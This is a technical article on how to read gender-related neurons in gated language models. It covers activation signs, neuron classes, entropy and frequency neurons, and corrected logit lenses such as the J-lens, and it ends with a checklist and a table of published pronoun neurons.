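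So the list labelled "suppressed" may contain the words that a neuron promotes in practice. Neuron 10972 in layer 30 of OLMo-7B promotes "when" if its activation is negative, which happens when the stream points to time-related words but not to "when" itself. One of its largest negative activations is on the last word of "puts you on multiple webpages at". The obvious continuation is "once", but Gerstner and Schütze found a web page with "at when" in the same passage. They suspect that a program paraphrased the text by swapping synonyms and that the model learned from the result. Shone and Dunlap note that the "John" neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct likewise has an open gate only when its activation is negative.

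The gender contrast score has the same ambiguity. Its size shows how far a neuron's output vector separates feminine from masculine words, but its sign depends on which of the two equivalent versions training happened to produce. So counting positive and negative scores in a gated model can't show whether the model has more feminine neurons than masculine ones.

It is better to treat each neuron as two poles, as Cammarata does. The positive pole promotes the tokens at the top of the list, and the negative pole promotes those at the bottom. Both can matter. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons in a Qwen model have most of their influence on later computation when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. But many neurons activate much more strongly at one pole than at the other. In the OLMo neurons that Gerstner and Schütze examined, the pole with the larger activations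 was often also easier to interpret. The weights give two candidate lists, and finding out which one the model uses usually requires running text through it.

### Sorting passages by sign

GLUScope is a free tool for doing this. Gerstner and Schütze ran OLMo-7B-0424 on a sample of about 20 million tokens from its public training text. The run took around five days on one graphics processor. For every neuron, they recorded how often each of the four sign combinations occurred. Within each combination, they stored the averages and the 16 most extreme cases for the gate value, the gate value after SiLU, the up value and the final activation.

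A GLUScope page puts these figures in a table with one column per combination, followed by the passages that produced the extreme values. At its release in February 2026, the tool covered only this model, and the website had pages for a few selected neurons. Users can generate a page for any other neuron in the model in about a minute or less. The pages don't include token lists, so anyone looking for gender neurons has to compute the projections separately and then look up the candidates.

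Gerstner and Schütze use the "again" neuron as their case study. Its output vector points towards "again", and its gate and up vectors both point away from it. In 67.7% of the activations, the gate value was positive and the up value was negative, which made the activation negative. This is unexpected because the gate and up vectors are so similar that their values should have the same sign most of the time, making the activation positive. In the strongest of these negative cases, the next word was usually an adverb like "meanwhile", "instead" or "later", and the neuron suppressed "again". Its role may be to rule out a similar but wrong adverb.

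In another 17.3% of cases, both values were negative, so the activation was positive. In the strongest examples, the neuron raised the logit of "again" where that was the correct or at least a plausible next word, such as after "once". Gerstner and Schütze found no obvious pattern in the two remaining combinations.

The double-negative activations were never larger than 1.58, while the neuron's overall extremes were 3.48 and −5.12. A tool that kept only the largest positive and negative activations would have missed the passages that make the most sense of the neuron's token list. This is one neuron, chosen partly because the researchers expected it to be interpretable, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. But it is a reason to be careful with gender neurons, because if one promoted "she" only through double negatives, its strongest activations could make it look like a neuron for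 something else.

Experiments that remove weak activations may also remove these. Tigges and colleagues ran such an experiment on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward blocks. According to *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen blocks for each token and set the others to zero. Tigges and colleagues also describe restoring the model's reasoning with "double-negative activations", presumably those where the gate and up values are both negative. A cut-off based on strength would delete most of these, because SiLU limits the contribution of a negative gate value to 0.28 in size. If putting them back restores reasoning, the size of an activation is an imperfect guide to its importance.

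### Reinforcing or reversing what is already there

Two neurons can have identical token lists and opposite effects on gender. Suppose both have "she" at the top and "he" at the bottom, but when the residual stream already leans towards "she", one has a positive activation and the other a negative one. The first strengthens the lean and the second weakens it.

The weights often show which of these a neuron does. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* compares each neuron's input vectors with its output vector, using the cosine, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. It sorts neurons into six classes, counting a cosine as clearly different from zero if it is beyond 0.5 or −0.5. The last column below applies the idealised version of each class to an invented neuron whose output vector separates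 "she" from "he":

| Class | Up vector and output vector | Gate vector and output vector | Effect of the invented neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | same direction | same or opposite | strengthens one gender when it is present |
| Conditional enrichment | same direction | unrelated | strengthens whichever gender is present, if the gate is open |
| Depletion | opposite | same or opposite | weakens one gender when it is present |
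| Conditional depletion | opposite | unrelated | weakens whichever gender is present, if the gate is open |
| Proportional change | unrelated | same or opposite | responds to one gender by adding to it or subtracting from it, depending on the up value |
| Orthogonal output | unrelated | unrelated | adds gender in response to something else |

Reversing the up and output vectors together doesn't change a neuron's class, so the classification avoids the ambiguity of the token list.

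Gerstner and Schütze applied this classification to 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. In Llama-3.2-3B, about a quarter of all neurons fell into one of the first five classes, rising to half in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of the neurons in those five classes were conditional enrichment neurons. All 12 models had many conditional enrichment neurons in their early-middle layers and shifted towards depletion in their final layers. The paper doesn't classify gender neurons separately, but these figures make it plausible that a middle-layer neuron with a she/he output vector would strengthen both genders, each in its own context.

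Real neurons rarely match the idealised classes. Their input and output vectors almost never point in exactly the same direction, so an "enrichment" neuron usually adds something related to what it detects. Gerstner and Schütze give the example of detecting "Ireland" and adding "Dublin". A gender neuron might detect a female person and add "she".

Two vectors can have related meanings even when their cosine is near zero. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but each has a cosine of about 0.71 with (1, 1). A gate vector and an up vector can therefore both test for the same concept even when they are perpendicular to each other. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking. It makes the neuron more selective, because both tests have to succeed before it has a large positive activation.

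### What it means to suppress a word

On a token list, suppressing "she" means lowering its logit. Researchers also use similar words for erasing information from the residual stream, which is a different operation. *Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models* (Kearney, 2023) describes "erasure neurons" in GPT-2 and GPT-J that detect a direction in the stream and subtract from it. Kearney also found "preserve neurons", which help keep existing information.

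Erasing a direction can raise a word's logit. Suppose the stream points 3 units towards "she" on a she/he scale, and a hypothetical conditional depletion neuron removes 1 unit, leaving 2 units towards "she". If the stream instead points 3 units towards "he", the same neuron moves it 1 unit towards "she", raising the logit of "she" and lowering that of "he". A real conditional depletion neuron, neuron 10900 in layer 29 of OLMo-7B, promotes "these" when the stream points away from "these" but towards words like "today" and "nowadays". This makes sense because "these days" would fit there.

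A neuron can also make "she" less likely without touching its logit at all, by promoting "he". Suppose "she" and "he" each start with a probability of 0.4 and "they" has the remaining 0.2. These are the results of changing one logit by 1:

| Change (invented example) | she | he | they |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 |
| Lower "she" by 1 | 0.197 | 0.535 | 0.268 |
| Raise "he" by 1 | 0.237 | 0.644 | 0.119 |

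In both cases, the odds of "he" over "she" become 2.72, so an experiment that compares only these two pronouns can't distinguish the cases. But "they" becomes more likely in one case and less likely in the other, so a neutral pronoun is worth measuring even in a study of masculine and feminine words.

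## Where the plain projection goes wrong, and the lenses that correct it

A neuron's token projection gives its direct effect on the logits, up to two factors that depend on the text. But much of a neuron's influence can pass through later layers or through the normalisation. Some of the highest-scoring tokens are also ones that the neuron never affects in practice. Researchers have built several corrected projections, usually called lenses, that fix some of these problems but not others.

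### Effects that pass through later layers

In a model with $L$ layers, the final residual stream is the stream after layer $\ell$ plus everything the later layers add:

$$h_L = h_\ell + \sum_{j=\ell+1}^{L} (A_j + F_j)$$

The later blocks compute their contributions from the stream, so the terms in the sum depend on $h_\ell$ too. Taking the derivative separates the two routes by which a small change in $h_\ell$ reaches the end:

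$$\frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_\ell} = I + \sum_{j=\ell+1}^{L} \frac{\partial (A_j + F_j)}{\partial h_\ell}$$

This square matrix is called the Jacobian. Each entry gives the change in one final coordinate per unit of change in one earlier coordinate. The identity matrix $I$ leaves a vector unchanged and corresponds to the direct effect. The sum is the indirect effect, which the plain projection omits. For a neuron in the last layer, the sum is empty and nothing is lost, but for a neuron in layer 2 of a 32-layer model, the projection omits thirty layers of computation.

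An invented model with two coordinates shows how the plain projection can miss a gender neuron this way. The first coordinate separates "she" (score 1) from "he" (score −1). The second records that the text is about a woman, and the unembedding matrix ignores it. A neuron with the output vector (0, 1) therefore scores zero for both pronouns. But if a later layer adds half of the second coordinate to the first, the neuron's contribution becomes (0.5, 1), which raises "she" by 0.5 and lowers "he" by 0.5.

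The plain projection may not become reliable until late in a model. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) connects image inputs to existing language models and applies the logit lens to the stream at each patch of a picture. It measures how often "dog" outscores "cat" on the dogs in six pictures, minus how often it does so on the cats in six others. In a very large model, this margin was weak and unstable before about layer 50, and it fell to zero near layers 25 and 41 to 43. Until about layer 45, "dog" beat "cat" even on the cats, so the lens favored "dog" whatever the picture showed. A comparison of "he" with "she" could easily have the same bias, so a lead for "he" means little unless it is compared with the lead on neutral text.

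### Neurons that act through the normalisation

Neurons can also affect the output indirectly through the final normalisation, even when they are in the last layer. Neuron 945 in layer 23 of GPT-2 medium, which has large weights and a nearly flat token list, is an example of an entropy neuron. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how these neurons work.

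They split the unembedding matrix of GPT-2 small into 768 perpendicular directions and ranked them by how strongly they affect the logits. The effect drops sharply to almost nothing around direction 755, so a vector can grow in the last dozen or so directions without noticeably changing any token's score. Six neurons in the last layer write almost exclusively in those directions, so they shrink all the logits together through the normalisation, as neuron 945 does.

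To measure this, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average and recorded the change in the model's loss (its average error in predicting the next token) over 25,600 tokens of web text. They did this once with the normalisation free to respond, which gives the total effect $TE$, and once with its divisor held fixed, which gives the direct effect $DE$. The share that passes through the normalisation is then

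$$1 - \frac{DE}{TE}$$

The direct and total effects did not differ significantly for 100 random neurons, but they differed greatly for the six entropy neurons. For some of those six, the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total. Llama-2-7B, Pythia, Phi-2 and Gemma 2B also have entropy neurons.

Entropy neurons can also look like gender neurons in an experiment. Suppose the logit for "he" is 2 higher than the logit for "she" after a sentence about a pilot, which makes "he" about 7.4 times as likely. An entropy neuron that shrinks every logit by a fifth reduces the gap to 1.6, so "he" is only about 5 times as likely. Anyone who tested only sentences about pilots and guards would conclude that the neuron promotes "she". After a sentence about a nurse, where "she" is more likely, the same neuron would seem to promote "he".

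### Connections with no useful function

Even a large direct effect may have no purpose. A model has far more concepts and tokens to connect than its vectors have coordinates, so the connections have to share coordinates, and strengthening one changes others. The unwanted connections that result are called interference weights. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), a study from Anthropic, shows them in a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters. The researchers multiplied out every path through the model to get one number per connection. For a connection that ends at the vocabulary, this is the same calculation as a token projection.

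One of their examples is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", which the model completes correctly by predicting "E" after "IN". The strongest direct connection from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training set. Whenever this connection changes the output, it makes the prediction worse.

The study rates connections on two measures. Helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when the researchers remove the connection, so a negative value means that the model does better without it. Effectiveness estimates how far the connection moves the output probabilities in either direction:

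$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\text{Var}_p(a)\right]$$

Here $a$ lists the changes the connection makes to the logits, and the variance weights each token by its probability $p$ in that context. If a connection changes only one logit, the variance reduces to $a^2p(1-p)$. A big push on a token that has no chance of coming next therefore counts for almost nothing. In an invented sentence where a pronoun is due, three feminine tokens might compare like this:

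| Token (invented) | Change in logit | Probability beforehand | Effectiveness, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| she | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.026 |
| herself | 1 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| actress | 2 | 0.00001 | 0.00002 |

A token list would put "actress" first and "she" last. Ranking by effectiveness reverses the order.

In the real model, the connection from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective connections from "IN". Sorting the connections by effectiveness instead of raw size moved "utions" down the list and "E" up to second place. Removing the least effective 70% of connections raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, which lowers the probability of the correct token by about 1% on a typical prediction. Removing 85% raised the loss by 0.1 nats, which lowers that probability by about 10%.

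Large weights aren't always misleading. For one unit that responds to Chinese text, the strongest connections were to pieces of Chinese characters, and they were helpful. For another, which responds mainly to word endings in French and other European languages, the strongest connections were to Arabic script, and they were ineffective and harmful. The raw scores don't distinguish the two cases. Sorting by effectiveness only partly solves this, since some harmful connections still rank near the top among helpful ones.

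The model is very small and has no normalisation, and the units are learned features instead of neurons, so the percentages shouldn't be carried over to Llama or Qwen. The study reports that connections are generally easier to interpret for features than for neurons, so there is little reason to expect cleaner lists from neurons.

### What ten tokens leave out

A top-ten list for a model with 128,256 tokens shows less than 0.01% of the neuron's scores. If the scores followed a bell curve, a token would need to be about 3.8 standard deviations above the mean to make the list. At three standard deviations above the mean, " she" would rank about 170th and be left out, even though it is a common word and raising its score might affect real text more than raising the scores of all ten tokens shown.

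Rare tokens take up a disproportionate share of the places on top-token lists. A possible reason, based on the effectiveness formula, is that when a token's probability is close to zero almost everywhere, a wrong score for it adds almost nothing to the loss, so training does little to correct it. A longer unembedding row also makes a token more likely to appear by chance. If some rare tokens had rows one and a half times as long as the others, each would appear on a top-ten list nearly eighty times as often by chance alone.

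Stolfo and colleagues identified token frequency neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M, including neurons 417 and 2017. These neurons raise or lower every token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. Suppose "he" is twice as common as "she" in the training text. A neuron that adds half the natural logarithm of each token's frequency would raise "he" over "she" by 0.35. It would get a masculine contrast score without having anything to do with gender.

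A token's score also merges all the meanings of the token. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) gives the example of "bug", which has one unembedding row for both the insect and the software fault. On the prompt "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", the logit lens ranks "bug" above "insect" but can't separate the contributions of the two senses. The paper's method, Sparse Readout Prism, breaks the rows into shared components and measures how much each one adds. A decomposition like this might separate the possessive "her" from the object "her", which a plain token list can't do.

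### Themes in noise

People find patterns in random lists, as the graduate students did when Geva and colleagues gave them random vectors. Some of these patterns are real, because related words tend to have similar unembedding rows, and any vector that raises one of them will tend to raise the rest. If the rows for "he" and "him" have a cosine of 0.6, and a random vector gives "he" a score four standard deviations above the mean, the expected score for "him" is 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. A pattern like this comes from the vocabulary, so it isn't evidence about the neuron.

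This makes " her", " she", "She" and " hers" closer to one piece of evidence than to four independent ones. Unrelated feminine words, such as "actress" and "daughter", add somewhat more evidence. Masculine words at the opposite end of the list add further evidence if the vector doesn't simply raise or lower words about people.

The remedy is to run the same analysis on something that should give no result. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their study of neurons. *Silent Dissent* (2026) uses lenses to look for an entity that a model represents internally but leaves out of its output. It subtracts the hit rate for an unrelated control entity from the hit rate for the real one. A hit means the entity is among the top 100 tokens, which is only 0.04 to 0.08% of the vocabularies involved. For the gender contrast score, word sets unrelated to gender serve as the control.

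### The tuned lens

The earliest systematic correction dealt with the later layers. For each layer, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, trained a matrix $B_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$ to translate the stream into the coordinates of the last layer:

$$\text{tuned lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(B_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

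$W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. Training adjusts $B_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to bring the result as close as possible to the model's final probabilities. On models with up to 20 billion parameters, the trained lens predicted the output better than the logit lens and with less bias towards particular tokens. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), the logit lens had failed completely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

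The tuned lens is good for finding the layer where a model's next-word prediction settles, but it's worse for reading neurons because it learns correlations. Suppose a stream that contains "nurse" is usually followed by "she" in the training text. The lens could then learn to translate "nurse" into "she" at layer 3, even if the later layers don't do this. A neuron that writes "nurse" would then look like a feminine neuron. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* reports a similar effect on problems with unspoken intermediate steps, where the tuned lens tends to skip to the final answer.

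Training these lenses also takes a lot of compute. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) estimates that a full set for Llama-3-405B would have more than 200 billion parameters. Its method, OmniLens, uses smaller matrices and applies the same kind of lens to the outputs of attention and feed-forward blocks as well as to the residual stream.

### The J-lens

The J-lens replaces the learned translation with the model's own average response. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They ran a model on 1,000 prompts that resembled its training text. At each layer, they computed how a small change to the stream at position $t$ would change the final stream at that position and every later one. Averaging all these Jacobians gives one matrix per layer:

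$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \geq t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

To interpret a stream, one multiplies it by $J_\ell$ and then continues with the normalisation and the unembedding matrix as usual. The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix. For a single neuron, the corrected score of token $t$ becomes

$$s^{J}_t = w_t \cdot (\gamma \odot J_\ell v_k)$$

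with the same symbols as in the plain projection. Shone and Dunlap use the J-lens on output vectors in this way.

The condition $t' \geq t$ matters for gender. In "The nurse is a", a plain projection describes only how a neuron that fires at "nurse" affects the next prediction, while the J-lens also includes effects that attention carries to later positions, where "woman" could follow. In the J-lens, then, a neuron promotes a word if it makes the model more likely to produce that word at some point, possibly much later. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was counting to five, for instance, its J-lens lists included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

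Averaging over contexts removes effects specific to a single sentence, but its main weakness is that it can also remove real effects. In the two-coordinate model above, a later layer added half of the second coordinate to the first. If it subtracted half in an equal number of other contexts, the average would be zero, and the neuron would again seem unrelated to pronouns. The average also covers every position in the prompts, whether or not the neuron fires there, so it doesn't show which promoted tokens are plausible when the neuron is active. The J-lens also doesn't specifically correct for interference weights.

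It doesn't help with entropy neurons in the last layer either, because $J_L$ is the identity matrix and the corrected list is the same as the plain one. The average is of effects on the stream before the final normalisation, and *REVEAL* (2026) points out that the effect of normalisation depends on the context. Averaging the effects on the stream and then applying the unembedding matrix is therefore not the same as averaging the effects on the logits.

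The J-lens works best in the middle of a model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that in Claude Sonnet 4.5 the lens is most informative from about 38 to 92% of the way through. Lists from earlier layers are noisy, and those from the last layers mostly show the next token. If the same range held for a 32-layer model like Llama-7B, it would run from about layer 12 to layer 29. Yu and Ananiadou list gender neurons in layers 11, 14 and 20, so the first would fall just outside that range and the other two inside it. *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, uses two-thirds of the depth for all its models.

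The layers where the J-lens works vary from model to model. In an image test with dogs and cats, it worked from the first layer of the very large model. In Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, it was weak and got worse with depth, and in the 4-billion model it worked only in the last layers. The logit lens did better in the late layers of all three Qwen models. Pronoun neurons may behave differently, but these results are a good reason to compute both lenses' token lists for a small model.

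The mismatch between layers may be less severe for neurons than for the stream as a whole. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output vector keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Belrose and colleagues had found that the statistics of the whole stream differ more between layers that are further apart. Both can be true because the stream contains much besides any one neuron's output. If Shone and Dunlap's result holds for gender neurons, a direction that separates "she" from "he" in one middle layer should also do so in neighbouring layers.

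Neuronpedia hosts ready-made J-lenses for several open models. Each lens belongs to the exact model whose Jacobians were used to compute it. It is easy to pick the wrong lens, because most open models come in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions. The Gemma lens that *Silent Dissent* found there came from the base version, so the paper computed a new one for the instruction-following model from 100 passages of Wikipedia text and kept the original only as a second check.

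*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* suggests that the J-lens and its successors could become a standard tool for auditing models after some further development, but calls the J-lens an "imperfect approximation" and says it may not help in any given investigation. This seems about right for neurons too. A clear gendered list from the J-lens is good evidence of what a neuron's output vector tends to do, but the lack of one is only weak evidence against a gendered effect, particularly for words that the tokenizer splits.

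### The R-lens, the S-lens and the J++ lens

The newer variants mostly try to get cleaner token lists from early layers. *The logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) describes many related variants, three of which matter most here.

Blank and colleagues' R-lens averages over text in the same way as the J-lens but computes the effect of each layer differently. An ordinary derivative describes only the effect of a very small change, so it can badly misstate what a component contributes. For example, SiLU, the gate function in Llama and Qwen, has its minimum at a gate value of about −1.28. The derivative there is zero, which implies that the gate value has no effect, but the output is −0.28. The R-lens instead uses the ratio of output to input, which is about 0.22 at that point. Where a neuron multiplies two terms, the R-lens gives each half the credit, because ordinary derivatives count the product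 twice. It also treats the divisor in each normalisation as a constant. These changes affect only how the lens traces effects back through the model, not what the model computes.

These small errors multiply over dozens of layers, so the benefit should be greatest in early ones. The evidence is mixed so far. The R-lens's developers report cleaner token lists in early layers, and *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides matched J-lens and R-lens pairs for eight open models. *U-Space* compared the two lenses on its measure of uncertainty and found strongly correlated results, with no improvement from the R-lens in early layers. Entropy neurons act by changing the divisor, so treating it as a constant also leaves out their effect.

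The S-lens is instead fitted to input tokens. This makes sense near the start of a model, where the stream contains little more than the identity of the current token. But if "she" is at the top of the resulting list, the neuron doesn't necessarily make "she" more likely as the next word. Its vector may resemble what the model holds after it has processed "she".

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) released the J++ lens in *Circuits Updates* in October to deal with positions in the text that give very noisy Jacobians and spoil the average. The lens sorts the streams at each layer into clusters, computes a separate Jacobian for each cluster and combines the Jacobians with learned weights, which mostly discard the bad clusters. It also traces effects the way the R-lens does and filters out tokens that appear on lists for no good reason. The result is still one matrix per layer, so it can replace $J_\ell$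 in the formula for a neuron's score.

In its makers' own tests, the J++ lens showed the unspoken intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey present this as an early result, and the tests covered reasoning steps rather than neurons. Still, the J++ lens is probably the best starting point for middle layers where someone has computed one, because the filter targets the spurious tokens that clutter a top-ten list.

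### The Neuron Lens and its 90%

The Neuron Lens is a database of neuron readings for two open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B. It reports that the readings qualitatively predict more than 90% of the results of steering, which means adding a neuron's output vector to the residual stream. It also reports that the readings are weaker in early layers, which fits experience with other lenses.

The figure is encouraging but easy to over-interpret, because "qualitatively" leaves room for judgment. If pushing a neuron makes the model talk about queens, that could count as a success whether the neuron was described as feminine, royal or British. A natural comparison is how often a description taken from another neuron in the same layer would also seem to fit.

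Steering also tests only the output side. It bypasses the neuron's input vectors, so a correct prediction shows that a vector pushes towards "she", but not whether the neuron ever fires where a pronoun could come next. The pushes can also be very large. *Neuron Persona Library*, a separate project, pushed each of the 442,368 neurons in Qwen3-8B up and down and asked the model "Who are you?", starting with a push 1.25 times as long as the typical residual stream. At such strengths, merely grouping the prompts into different batches changed about a third of the replies. Clear results were more stable, and 536 of 580 distinct personas reappeared when rerun in three different groupings.

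### A checklist for a gendered token list

1. Note the layer. Use the plain projection in the last few layers and a J-lens or J++ lens in the middle, computed for exactly the same version of the model. In the first third, treat any list as a hint.
2. Run text through the model to find out which sign the activation has when the neuron fires strongly.
3. Look up the scores and ranks of matched feminine and masculine words across the whole vocabulary, including the ones that didn't make the top ten.
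4. Count all the spellings and forms of one pronoun as a single piece of evidence.
5. Compute the same contrast for random mixtures of neurons from that layer, and for word pairs that have nothing to do with gender.
6. Check that the promoted words could plausibly come next, or soon after, in the passages where the neuron fires.
7. Change the neuron's activation in sentences that favour "she" and in sentences that favour "he", once with the final normalisation free and once with its divisor fixed.

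## Pronoun neurons and gendered-noun neurons in English

The clearest published examples of English gender neurons come from Yu and Ananiadou's study of Llama-7B and from *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze's study of Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B. Both papers give each neuron's layer, index and token list. The table groups ten of these neurons by the kinds of words their lists separate. All three models are gated, so a neuron promotes its top tokens when its activation is positive and its bottom tokens when its activation is negative. A word that appears twice represents two separate tokens, presumably with and without a leading space.

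The fifth column gives activations for the Llama-7B neurons and, for the other neurons, the predictions to which each contributed strongly. "All four cues" means explicit gender words, first names, gendered nouns and stereotypes.

| What the list separates | Neuron | Top tokens | Bottom tokens | Where it fires or contributes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine and masculine pronouns | Olmo-7B, layer 29, neuron 6458 | her, she, hers, herself, she | he, his, himself, his, His | Pronouns after names, gendered nouns and stereotypes; "female" or "male" after names and gendered nouns | Veloso and Schütze |
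| Feminine and masculine words of several kinds | Llama-7B, layer 11, neuron 17 | herself, woman, actress, lady, girl, femme | himself, male, mascul, Male, gentlemen, boy | 0.15 for "nurse", −0.04 for "guard" | Yu and Ananiadou |
| Feminine and masculine words of several kinds | Llama-7B, layer 14, neuron 6938 | himself, male, Male, mascul, males, his, boy | herself, woman, lady, actress, women, girl | −0.06 for "nurse", 0.18 for "guard" | Yu and Ananiadou |
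| Feminine and masculine words of several kinds | Llama-7B, layer 20, neuron 3114 | herself, mother, woman, daughter, sister, mom | himself, son, male, father, brother, boy | 1.09 for "nurse", −0.03 for "guard" | Yu and Ananiadou |
| Feminine words and a mixed group | Olmo-7B, layer 31, neuron 8077 | spokesman, ils, handsome, ico, Brothers | she, her, herself, She, woman | Pronouns after all four cues; gendered nouns after names | Veloso and Schütze |
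| Subject pronouns and other words | Olmo-7B, layer 28, neuron 8701 | they, he, she, They, they | his, don, did, everyone, our | Pronouns after all four cues | Veloso and Schütze |
| Object and subject pronouns | Olmo-7B, layer 30, neuron 5440 | him, them, Him, her, him | s, he, She, she, HE | Pronouns after all four cues | Veloso and Schütze |
| "him" and "he" | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 30, neuron 13342 | HIM, ihn, lád, him, ihm | he, He, He, he, .he | Pronouns after all four cues | Veloso and Schütze |
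| "him" and "he" | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 28, neuron 2183 | Him, him, HIM, him, ihn | he, he, .he, He, He | Pronouns after all four cues | Veloso and Schütze |
| "his" and "he" | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 30, neuron 6390 | his, his, himself, zijn, jeho | He, He, .He, he, _he | Pronouns after all four cues | Veloso and Schütze |

*GKnow* also lists three neurons for first names. A few of the tokens above are not English. The models almost certainly have many more gender neurons, since the papers print only examples.

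### Gender or grammar

Half of the neurons in the table separate grammatical forms instead of genders. The clearest case is neuron 5440 in Olmo-7B, which separates "him", "them" and "her" from "he" and "she". It matters for predicting "she", but it doesn't help the model choose between "she" and "he".

The three Llama-3.1-8B neurons are harder to classify because both ends of their lists are masculine. They may affect "her" and "she" in the same way, with the feminine forms a little further down the list, or they may affect only masculine pronouns. In the second case, the sign of a contrast score could depend on which pronouns are compared. Suppose a hypothetical neuron has a score of 1 for "him", −1 for "he" and 0 for feminine pronouns. Its contrast is +1 for "she" minus "he", which makes it look feminine, but −1 for "her" minus "him", which makes it look masculine.

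Neuron 6458 in Olmo-7B doesn't have this problem. Its top tokens include the subject, object and reflexive forms of "she" and the stand-alone possessive "hers", and its bottom tokens include the subject, possessive and reflexive forms of "he". No grammatical distinction other than gender would separate all the feminine forms from all the masculine ones. This neuron is the best example in either paper of a neuron for the gender of pronouns.

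Gendered nouns appear on the lists of all three Llama-7B neurons, but always alongside "herself" and "himself". Neither paper documents a neuron that separates gendered nouns but not pronouns. "Actress" appears on two of the ten lists and "queen" on none. But the lists have only five to seven tokens at each end, so a neuron for queens and duchesses could easily exist without being shown, and the neurons in the table may separate many nouns that aren't listed.

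There is also no documented example of a neuron for singular "they". Neuron 8701 in Olmo-7B has "they" at the top of its list of promoted tokens, but "he" and "she" are also on the list, so it promotes subject pronouns in general. You et al., who select neurons by activation, report some for gender-neutral language. The number of neurons they select peaks in the earliest layers and rises slightly again in later ones, especially for the neutral set in Llama 3.1. Those later neurons would be good candidates for a token projection.

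The labels need checking first, though. You and colleagues' score combines three measures: the difference in mean activation between one category and the others, measured in standard deviations; the same difference relative to the other categories' mean; and the difference in the log-odds of a positive activation. All three go down when activations become more negative. A gated neuron with large negative activations on feminine sentences would therefore score low for "feminine" and might be put in the masculine or neutral set.

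### Yu and Ananiadou's search

Yu and Ananiadou start with a model's prediction, such as "woman" after "The nurse is a", and look for the neurons that contribute most to it. For a feed-forward neuron with activation $m_k$ and output vector $v_k$, the score for a predicted word $w$ is

$$\text{Imp}_k = \log p(w \mid h + A + m_k v_k) - \log p(w \mid h + A)$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream from the previous layer and $A$ is what the current layer's attention block adds. Each probability comes from applying the unembedding matrix directly to the vector, as in the logit lens.

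Yu and Ananiadou call the highest-scoring neurons value neurons. These are mostly in deep layers, since the score leaves out effects through later layers. To find neurons in earlier layers, they use a second score based on attention. They split each attention head into "attention neurons", each of which has an input vector and an output vector, much like a feed-forward neuron. An attention neuron reads from earlier positions and writes to the current one. They find the attention neurons that contribute most to the prediction, then score each feed-forward neuron by summing the dot products of its output vector with those attention neurons' input vectors. Feed-forward neurons with high totals are called query neurons, because they help activate the value neurons.

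For their close analysis, they took the top 50 feed-forward value neurons, attention value neurons and feed-forward query neurons for the sentences "The nurse is a" and "The guard is a", then looked at neurons that ranked highly for both. Besides the three feed-forward neurons in the table, they found attention neuron 56 in head 7 of layer 18. Its top tokens include "himself", "gentleman", "male", "Male", "Mr" and "Men", and its bottom tokens include "herself", "actress", "femme", "girl", "Woman" and "Girl". Its activation was −0.41 in the nurse sentence and 0.38 in the guard sentence.

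The four neurons form a plausible chain. Neurons 17 and 6938 respond to the job title, the attention neuron carries the information to the end of the sentence, and neuron 3114 then promotes feminine words there. All eight activations have the expected sign, pushing towards feminine words for the nurse and masculine words for the guard. However, requiring a neuron to rank highly for both sentences favours neurons that push in opposite directions for the two. A neuron that promotes "woman" after "nurse" but is inactive after "guard" would be less likely to be selected, so these examples can't show how common two-sided gender neurons are.

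The score also measures the wrong thing if the aim is to find neurons that choose between genders. A neuron that raises every noun for a person gets a positive score for "woman" even if it raises "man" just as much. Comparing the two words directly avoids this:

$$\Delta\big[\log p(\text{woman}) - \log p(\text{man})\big] = \Delta z_{\text{woman}} - \Delta z_{\text{man}}$$

Softmax divides both probabilities by the same total, which cancels in their ratio. If we ignore any change in the normalisation, the right-hand side is the neuron's contrast score for this pair, multiplied by its activation and the normalisation factor. A neuron that raises both words' logits equally therefore scores zero.

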